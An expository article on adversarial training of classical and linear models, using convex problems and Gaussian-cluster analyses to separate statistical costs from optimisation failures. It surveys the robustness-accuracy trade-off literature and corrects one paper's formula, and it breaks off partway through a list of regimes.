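# Using convex learning problems to study adversarial training without optimisation confounds

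## Adversarial training, and why a convex problem isolates its statistical cost

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not spoil its predictions. It grew out of work on image classifiers. A neural network that labels photographs almost perfectly will often mislabel the same photographs after someone alters each pixel by an amount too small to see. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss on the unaltered training inputs, whereas adversarial training minimises the average loss after replacing each input with the worst version an adversary could make within fixed limits.

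The method makes networks harder to fool, but adversarially trained networks also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The reason is hard to establish for a network because nobody can guarantee that training has reached the lowest possible loss. A poor test result may come from too few training examples or from an algorithm that stopped before reaching that minimum. Some researchers therefore study much simpler models, such as linear regression, splines and linear classifiers, for which training is a convex problem. Every local minimum of the training loss is then a global minimum, and a solver can reliably reach one. If adversarial training still leads to more mistakes on ordinary inputs in these models, a failure to minimise the training loss cannot be the cause.

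### Standard risk and robust risk

Take an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, a target $y$, and a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$. Let $T(x)$ be the perturbation set, meaning every input that the adversary may put in place of $x$, with $x$ itself included. Most often it is a ball, $T(x)=\{x+\delta:\|\delta\|\le\epsilon\}$, whose radius $\epsilon$ refers to some chosen norm. Under the maximum norm, for instance, the adversary may move every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ at once. For a loss $\ell$, the standard risk is the expected loss on a fresh, unperturbed input, and the robust risk is the expected loss after the worst allowed perturbation:

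$$R_{\text{std}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],\qquad R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde x\in T(x)}\ell(f_\theta(\tilde x),y)\Big].$$

When the loss is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise, the standard and robust risks are the standard and robust errors, and accuracy is one minus the error. Since $T(x)$ contains $x$, a model's robust risk is never below its standard risk.

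Both are averages over a distribution that the person training the model does not know. Adversarial training works with $n$ samples instead and minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\tilde x_i\in T(x_i)}\ell(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),y_i).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centres its study of neural networks on this min-max problem. It approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes small steps in a direction that increases the loss and projects the input back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it.

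### A drop in accuracy with a perfect training fit

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) illustrated the puzzle with a few results on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, test set | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Standard accuracy, test set | 95.2% | 87.3% |
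| Robust accuracy, training set | not given | 100% |
| Standard accuracy, training set | 100% | 100% |

The 45.8%, 95.2% and 87.3% match figures that Mądry and colleagues had published for an adversary who could shift each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy by 42 points and lowers standard accuracy by about 8. Both networks fit their training images perfectly, so standard accuracy falls only on new images.

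This is odd from a statistician's point of view, because adversarial training adds the information that inputs close to a training input share its target, and one would expect a true constraint to help. Raghunathan and colleagues compare it to the Lasso, a form of regression that favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients and predicts better when the true solution has few.

There are four candidate explanations:

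- The two objectives conflict, so that no model does well on both, however much data there is.
- An accurate and robust model exists, but it lies outside the class of models that one is fitting.
- The class contains such a model, but the sample is too small to single it out.
- The sample would do, but the training algorithm fails to minimise its objective.

### Objectives in conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution on which the conflict is provable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a small mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is about $3/\sqrt d$. Any one weak feature is nearly useless, but their average has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt d$, so a classifier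 that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time. An adversary with a maximum-norm radius of $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which makes the same classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. With $d=10{,}000$, the radius is 0.06, much smaller than the strong feature, which has size 1.

Their theorem shows that any classifier with standard error at most $a$ has robust accuracy at most $a\,p/(1-p)$, no matter how much data it was trained on. At $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. After the shift, an example of class $+1$ whose strong feature is correct looks the same as an unshifted example of class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that gets the shifted $+1$ examples right must therefore get those $-1$ examples wrong, and the first kind is $p/(1-p)$ times as common as the second.

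*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler example. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between $-1$ and $+1$ in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts $+1$ has a standard error and a robust error of 50%. Zhang and colleagues write the robust error of any classifier as its standard error plus a boundary error, the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. The boundary error is 100% for the striped classifier and 0% for the constant one.

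In both examples the perturbation changes what the best answer is. Raghunathan and colleagues object that perturbations in computer vision are usually too small to notice and do not change the correct label. Their follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), adds that humans are already classifiers that are both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines exploit brittle features that people ignore, so human vision does not prove that a robust classifier could reach a network's 95% accuracy. That seems fair, and the CIFAR-10 numbers cannot settle the matter. In a constructed problem, however, the builder can stipulate that accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

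### A model class that is too small

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task where a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but a linear classifier cannot. Each of $d$ coordinates equals the label $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49, and the adversary may move each coordinate by up to ½. Taking the sign of the coordinates' sum gives a linear classifier whose standard error shrinks exponentially in $d$, because each coordinate leans towards $y$ by 0.02 on average and these leanings add up. The adversary can move each coordinate by much more than 0.02, and Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has a robust error bounded away from zero, whatever the dimension. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ before summing removes the perturbation completely, so this slightly more complex classifier is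 both accurate and robust. In a further construction, a one-coordinate rule has zero standard error, but any robust classifier needs exponential computing time.

Capacity matters in practice. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack ended up predicting a single class for every input, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. But the CIFAR-10 network in the table reached 100% robust accuracy on its training set, from which Raghunathan and colleagues infer that the model class is expressive enough. That makes a shortage of capacity an unlikely explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, but doesn't rule it out. As they note in their 2020 paper, deep networks can also fit randomly labelled data, so a perfect fit on the training set does not prove that the model class contains a function that is robust on unseen photographs.

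### Too little data, or a search that failed

The remaining two explanations are hard to separate in experiments with networks. The 2020 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues reports that the gap in standard error on CIFAR-10 narrows as the labelled training set grows, which suggests a shortage of data. But Tsipras and colleagues had seen robust models fall behind as training sets grew. With networks, a problem in the training run is always a possible cause of such a conflict.

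The suspicion is reasonable because the outer minimisation over a network's parameters is not convex and the inner maximisation over perturbations is not concave, so neither is guaranteed to find the optimum. Mądry and colleagues were still optimistic. When they restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly. Their training loss also fell steadily, even though their networks do not meet the conditions of Danskin's theorem, which would justify their gradient steps. This is decent evidence that first-order methods reach similar losses, though isolated perturbations with a much higher loss could still exist. Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. The same network had 50.0% accuracy against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20.

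Others ran into outright failures:

- *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) describes attempts to train on the handwritten digits of MNIST at $\epsilon=0.4$ from random initial weights. Changing the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and architecture did not produce a robust network.
- In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), a related form of robust training on MNIST got stuck for some random seeds at $\epsilon=0.1$. Every one of those seeds converged once training began at 0.05 and raised the radius gradually.
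- With a one-step attack as the inner maximiser, a CIFAR-10 network in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) finished with a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Ten steps of PGD during training gave 50.48% at the same radius.

Incomplete optimisation can even be mistaken for the trade-off between robust and standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues had reported that adversarial training on the full MNIST training set lowered standard accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small three-layer convolutional network at $\epsilon=0.3$ and a different weight initialisation, Xavier initialisation. At the same level of robust accuracy, the loss of standard accuracy disappeared, and the adversarially trained network had a slightly lower test error than the ordinary one. Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that the earlier model had not converged, even after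 many epochs. Initialisation made no difference to standard training but a large difference to adversarial training, so comparing the two methods under identical settings can put one at a disadvantage without anyone noticing.

This was a brief appendix note, with results averaged over two runs. It does not affect the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues or the drop on CIFAR-10. Still, for one dataset, researchers had presented an optimisation failure as evidence of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

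### What convexity removes

Suppose that for every fixed input $\tilde x$ the loss $\ell(f_\theta(\tilde x),y)$ is a convex function of $\theta$. This holds for the squared loss and the logistic loss whenever the prediction is linear in $\theta$. Write $g_{\tilde x}(\theta)$ for that loss and $G(\theta)=\max_{\tilde x\in T(x)}g_{\tilde x}(\theta)$ for its worst case. For any two parameter vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and any weight $a$ between 0 and 1,

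$$g_{\tilde x}(a\theta+(1-a)\theta')\le a\,g_{\tilde x}(\theta)+(1-a)\,g_{\tilde x}(\theta')\le a\,G(\theta)+(1-a)\,G(\theta').$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $\tilde x$, so the inequality still holds when we take the maximum over $\tilde x$ on the left. Hence $G$ is convex. A sum of such terms is also convex, with or without a convex penalty. Adversarial training therefore keeps the convexity of ordinary training for any perturbation set.

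Convexity in $\theta$ takes care of the outer search, but it doesn't help with the inner maximum, which must also be evaluated exactly. If $T(x)$ is a short list of points, a computer can try them all. Raghunathan and colleagues do this for a spline whose perturbation sets have three members each, and minimise the resulting maximum of squared losses with a general-purpose convex solver. If $T(x)$ is a ball and the model is linear in $x$ as well as in $\theta$, the maximum has a formula.

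### The worst perturbation of a linear model

Let the prediction be $x^\top\theta$. A perturbation $\delta$ affects the loss only through the change it makes to the prediction, $\delta^\top\theta$, so the $d$-dimensional attack reduces to a single number. By definition, the largest value of $\delta^\top\theta$ over $\|\delta\|\le1$ is the dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$. As $\delta$ ranges over the ball of radius $\epsilon$, the change in prediction therefore takes every value between $-\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$ and $+\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, $\|\theta\|_1$, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

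For the squared loss, the residual $y-x^\top\theta$ becomes $y-x^\top\theta-\delta^\top\theta$. The adversary makes it largest in absolute value by pushing it further in the direction it already has, which gives the formula that Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, take as their starting point:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(y-(x+\delta)^\top\theta\big)^2=\big(|y-x^\top\theta|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2.$$

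For classification with $y=\pm1$, take a loss $\phi$ that decreases in the margin $y\,x^\top\theta$, as the logistic loss does. The adversary now wants the smallest margin. The term $y\,\delta^\top\theta$ can fall to $-\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$, and so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(y\,(x+\delta)^\top\theta\big)=\phi\big(y\,x^\top\theta-\epsilon\|\theta\|_*\big).$$

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a version for any convex loss, increasing or not. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the endpoints, so comparing the two extreme shifts always gives the largest loss.

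For example, let $x=(1,2)$, $\theta=(0.5,-0.25)$ and $y=1$, and let the adversary have a maximum-norm radius of 0.1. The prediction is $0.5-0.5=0$, so the residual and the ordinary squared loss are both 1. The dual norm of $\theta$ is $0.5+0.25=0.75$, so the worst-case loss is $(1+0.1\times0.75)^2=1.075^2\approx1.156$. The perturbation $\delta=(-0.1,+0.1)$ produces this loss by moving the input to $(0.9,2.1)$, where the prediction is $0.45-0.525=-0.075$ and the residual is 1.075. If the same numbers are treated as a classification problem with label $+1$, the perturbation lowers the margin from 0 to $-0.075$ and raises the logistic loss from 0.693 to 0.731.

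Multiplying out the square helps to see what adversarial training does to a linear model:

$$\big(y-x^\top\theta\big)^2+2\epsilon\,|y-x^\top\theta|\,\|\theta\|_*+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2.$$

The extra terms penalise large coefficients, much as ordinary regularisation does. With a maximum-norm adversary the penalty involves $\|\theta\|_1$, as in the Lasso, and with a Euclidean adversary it involves $\|\theta\|_2$, as in ridge regression. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, Ribeiro and colleagues varied the strength of maximum-norm adversarial training and of the Lasso, and found the resulting coefficients almost indistinguishable. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) also describes adversarial training of linear classifiers as a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. The match with ordinary regularisation is not exact, because the middle term grows with the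 residual. In the example this term contributes 0.15 of the additional 0.156, but it would contribute nothing at a point that the model fitted exactly.

The robust objective pulls a linear model towards small coefficients. Whether that raises or lowers its standard risk depends on the true coefficients and the amount of data, and we can work out both effects without considering the optimiser.

### Perturbations that leave the target alone

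A convex problem can still contain a conflict between the two objectives, and removing it requires a condition on the perturbations. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call a perturbation consistent when the target has the same distribution at the perturbed input as at the original, so that $P(y\mid\tilde x)=P(y\mid x)$ for every $\tilde x$ in $T(x)$. Under this condition the true function minimises both population risks. The proof, from their appendix, takes a few lines.

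Use the squared loss and let $f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$, which has the lowest standard risk of any function. Consistency gives $f^*(\tilde x)=f^*(x)$ throughout $T(x)$. The adversary therefore cannot change the prediction of $f^*$ at all, and its robust risk equals its standard risk. For any other function $f$,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\ge R_{\text{std}}(f)\ge R_{\text{std}}(f^*)=R_{\text{rob}}(f^*).$$

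The first inequality holds because $x$ belongs to $T(x)$, and the second because $f^*$ is optimal for the standard risk. The same argument works for classification error under the weaker assumption that the perturbation doesn't change which label is most likely, even if it changes the label probabilities.

Given infinite data, then, standard and adversarial training have the same target, provided the model class contains $f^*$. If adversarial training does worse on a finite sample from such a problem, and a solver has found the global minimum for both methods, the difference must come from how each objective uses the limited sample, because conflicting targets, limited model capacity and failed optimisation have all been ruled out.

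### What the builder has to choose

The builder first chooses the input distribution, which determines which inputs are common and which are rare. This choice matters because standard risk weights a model's mistakes by how often the inputs occur, whereas adversarial training penalises mistakes on perturbed inputs that may almost never occur.

Consistency is easiest to lose when choosing the perturbation set. Suppose the targets follow $y=x^\top\theta^*$ plus noise, and the adversary can move $x$ anywhere in a ball around it. Moving $x$ in a direction that is not perpendicular to $\theta^*$ changes the true target, so the ball is consistent only if $\theta^*=0$. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) studies this case with independent Gaussian features and a Euclidean ball. The standard and adversarial risks are both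 convex in $\theta$, but a trade-off between them remains even with unlimited data. The cost of adversarial training here therefore comes partly from this conflict and partly from limited data, and Javanmard and colleagues have to calculate the first part separately. To keep perturbations consistent, one must either restrict them to directions that $f^*$ ignores or choose an $f^*$ that is flat around each training input, like the staircase function of Raghunathan and colleagues.

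The model class must contain $f^*$, or the problem turns into one like Nakkiran's. It must also keep the loss convex, which in practice means the model must be linear in its parameters. The model can still be linear in fixed nonlinear features of the input, as a spline is. With such features, the closed-form maximum no longer applies to a ball around $x$, because the perturbation passes through the features first.

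The loss must also be convex. The squared loss is a natural choice for regression. In classification, the goal is to minimise the share of inputs misclassified, but this share is not convex and is in general NP-hard to minimise even without an adversary, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A convex surrogate such as the logistic loss must therefore be used instead, and its minimiser can have a high robust error.

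The last component is the regulariser, which determines which function is chosen when several fit the training data equally well. When a model has more parameters than training points, many parameter vectors reach the same minimum of the training loss. Convexity ensures that they are equally good on the training set, but their predictions elsewhere can differ widely. The regulariser selects among them through a penalty on the size or curvature of the function, or through a rule such as taking the smallest parameter vector that fits. Adversarial training adds constraints, and the regulariser determines whatever those constraints leave unspecified. If it does so badly, even a true constraint can make the fitted function worse.

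## Classifying two Gaussian clusters: how the amount of data matters

Nobody can calculate how many photographs a network needs before it becomes robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, do the equivalent calculation for a much older problem, telling apart two clusters of normally distributed points. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

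$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma g,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the centre of the positive class and $g$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. The centre has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size 1, and the noise $\sigma$ may be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. The adversary may move every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$.

A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $x^\top\theta$. Its margin $y\,x^\top\theta$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\theta^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|_2$, and the worst perturbation lowers it by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$. With $\bar\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal number exceeds $t$, both errors have exact formulas:

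$$\text{standard error}=\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\theta^*}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}\right),\qquad \text{robust error}=\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\theta^*-\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}\right).$$

### One example is enough for standard accuracy

Suppose the training set is a single pair $(x,y)$ and the classifier uses $\hat\theta=yx$ as its weights. These weights equal $\theta^*$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. For example, let $d=10^8$, about the number of colour values in a 33-megapixel photograph. If every coordinate of $\theta^*$ is 1 and $\sigma=50$, each weight is almost entirely noise.

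The classifier still works because its mean margin $\hat\theta^\top\theta^*$ is the sum of $10^8$ small signals with the same sign, plus noise that mostly cancels. This mean is close to $10^8$, and the standard deviation of the margin is about $50\times500{,}100$, or $2.5\times10^7$. The mean is thus four standard deviations above zero, which gives a standard classification error of about 0.003%.

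For large $\sigma$, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is roughly $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$, so the noise can grow like $d^{1/4}$ but no faster. Schmidt and colleagues prove that in this range, a single training example gives a standard classification error of at most 1% with high probability.

### Robustness takes on the order of √d examples

Now suppose the adversary can move each coordinate by up to $\epsilon=\tfrac14$. This lets it lower the margin by up to $\epsilon\|\hat\theta\|_1$. Noise doesn't cancel in this norm, because it is a sum of absolute values. A weight with noise of standard deviation 50 has an average absolute value of about 40, so $\|\hat\theta\|_1$ is about $4\times10^9$, and the adversary can lower the margin by about $10^9$. That is ten times the mean margin, so the robust error is practically 100%.

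The linear class contains a classifier that is both accurate and robust, so the two goals hardly conflict here. With $\theta^*$ as the weights, the adversary can remove only a quarter of the mean margin, leaving it 150 standard deviations above zero. The single example is not enough to find these weights, and the adversary exploits the noise in the estimate.

Averaging reduces that noise. Schmidt and colleagues use the label-weighted sample mean,

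$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i,$$

whose coordinates have noise $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Since $\|\theta^*\|_1\le d$, the sum $\|\hat\theta\|_1$ is at most about $d\,(1+0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n)$, and the mean margin after the attack is at least about

$$d\left(1-\epsilon-0.8\,\frac{\epsilon\sigma}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

This is positive once $n$ exceeds $(0.8\,\epsilon\sigma/(1-\epsilon))^2$. When $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, this threshold is of order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. In the numerical case it is just under 180, and with 200 examples the robust error is negligible. Their theorem shows that, for $\epsilon$ between $\tfrac14d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. Below that range, one example still suffices.

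### A lower bound for every learning algorithm

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with less data, up to a logarithmic factor. They draw the coordinates of $\theta^*$ independently from a standard normal distribution and ask what a learner can know about $\theta^*$ after seeing $n$ examples.

By Bayes' rule, the distribution of $\theta^*$ given the training data is again normal, with a mean $z$ that depends on the data. Each coordinate of $z$ has variance $n/(n+\sigma^2)$ across training sets, so $z$ is small when $n$ is well below $\sigma^2$. Given the training data, a new positive example is normal around $z$ and a new negative example is normal around $-z$, with the same spread. If no coordinate of $z$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract $z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution,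 so any classifier is wrong at least half the time.

The largest of $d$ standard normal numbers is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ in size, so the attack works up to roughly $n=\epsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\ln d)$. This means that when $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, a learner with fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, which is at best marginally better than always giving the same answer.

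The logarithm matters at ordinary sizes. For $d=10^8$, $\sigma=50$ and $\epsilon=\tfrac14$, the argument shows that no algorithm can get an average robust error below 48% with four examples, but with ten it rules out almost nothing. The bound has to be an average over possible centres, because a method that happened to guess one particular $\theta^*$ would need no data.

This result rules out an optimisation failure more firmly than convexity can. A convex problem guarantees that a solver has minimised one objective over one class of models, but a sceptic can still propose a different loss, a larger class or a better regulariser. Schmidt and colleagues define a learning algorithm as any function from $n$ examples to a classifier, with unlimited computing time. This definition includes deep networks, exhaustive search and methods that don't minimise an objective. Computing the sample mean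 doesn't involve an iterative search either. The attack depends only on $z$, not on the learning method, so the same perturbation fools every classifier trained on those examples.

However, the theorem concerns robust error, so it explains why robust accuracy can be poor on new inputs despite a perfect fit, but not why adversarial training should lower standard accuracy. The sample mean doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, and the standard accuracy of the classifier it defines improves with more data.

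Not every distribution has such a gap. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs with coordinates of $\pm1$, much like Nakkiran's. One example is again enough for good standard accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But if each input coordinate is first rounded to $\pm1$, the classifier learned from one example withstands any perturbation smaller than 1. Their experiments are consistent with this: a fixed thresholding layer considerably reduced the number of images a network needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

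### Unlabelled inputs can fill the gap

In the Gaussian model, a label only indicates whether an input's cluster is centred at $\theta^*$ or $-\theta^*$. Almost all the information about $\theta^*$ is in the inputs, so the additional examples may not need labels. Three papers proved versions of this in 2019.

Self-training first uses a few labelled examples to fit a classifier with decent standard accuracy. This classifier labels a large set of new inputs, and the learner averages those inputs weighted by the guessed labels. If a share $p$ of the guesses is wrong, the average is close to $(1-2p)\,\theta^*$. Shrinking all weights by a common factor changes no prediction, so the wrong labels do little harm. They also add a small bias towards the first classifier, because the mislabelled points are the ones whose noise carried them across its boundary. At $p=1\%$ this bias has a length of about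 $0.05\sigma$, which is 2.7 in the numerical case, while the useful term $(1-2p)\,\theta^*$ has a length of 9,800.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) shows that self-training reaches high robust accuracy in this model even when the labelled examples alone cannot give any useful robustness. According to *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), the number of unlabelled examples required matches the number of labelled examples in Schmidt and colleagues' result, up to constant factors. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a Gaussian mixture.

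So the learner needs fewer labels, but still needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ inputs. The argument also relies on two well-separated clusters and on unlabelled inputs from the same distribution. Self-training in regression, where the target is a number rather than a sign, needs a different justification.

### Exact rates, and a different best classifier

As $n$ grows, the sample mean converges to $\theta^*$, which gives the best standard classifier when the noise is equal in all directions. But the best robust classifier can be different, a flaw in using the sample mean that does not appear in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues.

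Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, allow any noise covariance $\Sigma$ and a wide range of perturbation sets, including balls in all the usual norms. Let $z$ now be the allowed shift that brings the class centre closest to the origin, with distances measured relative to the noise. The best robust classifier is the best standard classifier for clusters centred at $\pm(\theta^*-z)$. Its robust error is $\bar\Phi(r/2)$, where

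$$r=2\sqrt{(\theta^*-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\theta^*-z)}$$

is the distance between the two shifted centres.

For a maximum-norm adversary and $\Sigma=I$, the shift moves each coordinate of $\theta^*$ towards zero by $\epsilon$ and sets any coordinate smaller than $\epsilon$ to zero. One of the cases that Dan and colleagues simulate has 50 coordinates, $\epsilon=0.1$, and a centre with first coordinate 1.1 and all others 0.1. The best robust classifier uses only the first coordinate. The error formulas give the following values with unlimited data:

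| Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the sample mean, $\theta^*$ | 9.6% | 19.9% |
| First coordinate only | 13.6% | 15.9% |

The two objectives conflict here, as they do in the example that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, and more data won't remove the conflict. It did not appear in the numerical case with all coordinates equal to 1, because shrinking equal coordinates by the same amount leaves the direction unchanged.

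Dan and colleagues replace $\theta^*$ and $\Sigma$ with their sample estimates and find $z$ by solving a convex quadratic programme. The robust error of the resulting classifier exceeds the best possible one by at most a constant times $r\,e^{-r^2/8}\,d/n$ as $n$ grows. They also prove a lower bound on this excess of order $e^{-(1/8+o(1))r^2}\,d/n$ for any estimator, so the rate is optimal up to lower-order terms in $r$. The proof reduces the robust problem to an ordinary one with the same $r$. Robust learning is therefore hardly slower than standard learning of two clusters that are as close together as these are after the shift.

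The size of the slowdown on the original clusters depends on the adversary. With a Euclidean ball and $\Sigma=I$, the exponential factors in the two rates differ by a factor of $e^{\epsilon\|\theta^*\|-\epsilon^2/2}$. This factor is below 3 for $\epsilon\le1/\|\theta^*\|$, but it is about 90 when $\|\theta^*\|=5$ and $\epsilon=1$.

### Adversarial training with a linear loss

Adversarial training minimises an average worst-case loss, which none of these estimators does. Two papers with overlapping authors analyse it on Gaussian clusters: *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020). Both use the loss $-y\,x^\top\theta$, the negative of the margin, and restrict every weight to lie between $-W$ and $W$, because otherwise scaling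 up the weights could lower the loss without limit.

The exact solution takes a few lines. Let $u$ be the label-weighted sample mean. The worst perturbation adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$ to the loss of every example, so adversarial training minimises

$$-u^\top\theta+\epsilon\|\theta\|_1=\sum_{j=1}^d\big(-u_j\theta_j+\epsilon|\theta_j|\big).$$

Each coordinate is a separate problem. Moving $\theta_j$ away from zero in the direction of $u_j$ changes the loss at a rate of $\epsilon-|u_j|$, and moving it the other way always raises the loss. Hence

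$$\theta_j=\begin{cases}W\,\mathrm{sign}(u_j)&\text{if }|u_j|>\epsilon,\\0&\text{if }|u_j|<\epsilon.\end{cases}$$

Adversarial training keeps a feature, at full weight, only if the absolute value of its sample mean exceeds $\epsilon$. Ordinary training corresponds to $\epsilon=0$ and keeps every feature.

On unperturbed test data, feature $j$ adds $\theta^*_j\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_j]$ to the expected margin. Call this its gain:

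$$\text{gain}_j=W\theta^*_j\big[P(u_j>\epsilon)-P(u_j<-\epsilon)\big],\qquad u_j\sim\mathcal N(\theta^*_j,\sigma^2/n).$$

Suppose one feature has true mean 1, noise standard deviation 1 and weight bound 1, and let $\epsilon=1.2$. With one example, the sample mean $u$ exceeds 1.2 with probability 0.421 and falls below $-1.2$ with probability 0.014, so the gain is about 0.41. With 100 examples, the standard deviation of $u$ is only 0.1. Exceeding 1.2 then requires $u$ to be more than two standard deviations above the true mean, and the gain drops to 0.02.

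| Examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial, $\epsilon=0.5$ | Adversarial, $\epsilon=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

At $\epsilon=1.2$, classifiers trained on small samples do better by chance. Noise sometimes pushes the sample mean over the cut-off, so the classifier keeps a feature that is useful on ordinary inputs. As the sample grows, the classifier discards this feature more reliably.

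Min and colleagues use a different formula, which they credit to Chen and colleagues: $\theta_j=W\,\mathrm{sign}(u_j-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u_j))$. It agrees with the solution above when $|u_j|>\epsilon$. When $0<|u_j|<\epsilon$, it gives the feature full weight with the wrong sign, which does not minimise the robust loss. For example, with $u_j=0.5$, $\epsilon=1.2$ and $W=1$, the formula gives a weight of $-1$, where the robust loss is 1.7, compared with 0.7 at $+1$ and 0 at a weight of zero. This error matters much more for one of the two papers than for the other, where it has little effect.

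### A widening gap

Chen and colleagues study the difference in standard risk between adversarially and ordinarily trained models. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than every class mean $\theta^*_j$, their theorem says that the gap first widens with more data and later closes. The widening lasts for a number of examples of order

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\theta^*_j}\right)^2\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon/\theta^*_j}$$

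when all coordinates are alike, which grows without limit as $\epsilon$ approaches the class mean. If $\epsilon$ is larger than every class mean, the gap widens forever towards a finite limit.

Correcting the published formula does not change these trends. Where the sample mean falls below the cut-off, the formula changes a weight from $W$ to $-W$ instead of to zero, which doubles the change. The true gap is therefore half the published one at every sample size, and the limit for a strong adversary is $W\sum_j\theta^*_j$ rather than twice that.

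The gap can widen even when more data helps both models. In the table's $\epsilon=0.5$ column, it grows from 0.06 to 0.11 between one and four examples because ordinary training improves faster, although the adversarially trained model also improves throughout. Adversarial training can also have the lower error. For one-dimensional linear regression with standard normal inputs and a single example, Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary least squares has an infinite expected error, because the input may lie very close to zero. The penalty in the robust loss keeps the adversarial estimate's error finite.

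### When more data helps, hurts, or does both

Min and colleagues drop the comparison with ordinary training and ask whether the standard risk of the adversarially trained model rises or falls with $n$. They prove that there are constants $0<\delta_1<\delta_2<1$, without giving their values, that separate three regimes:

- With a weak adversary, where $\epsilon$ is below $\delta_1$ times the smallest class mean, more data always helps.
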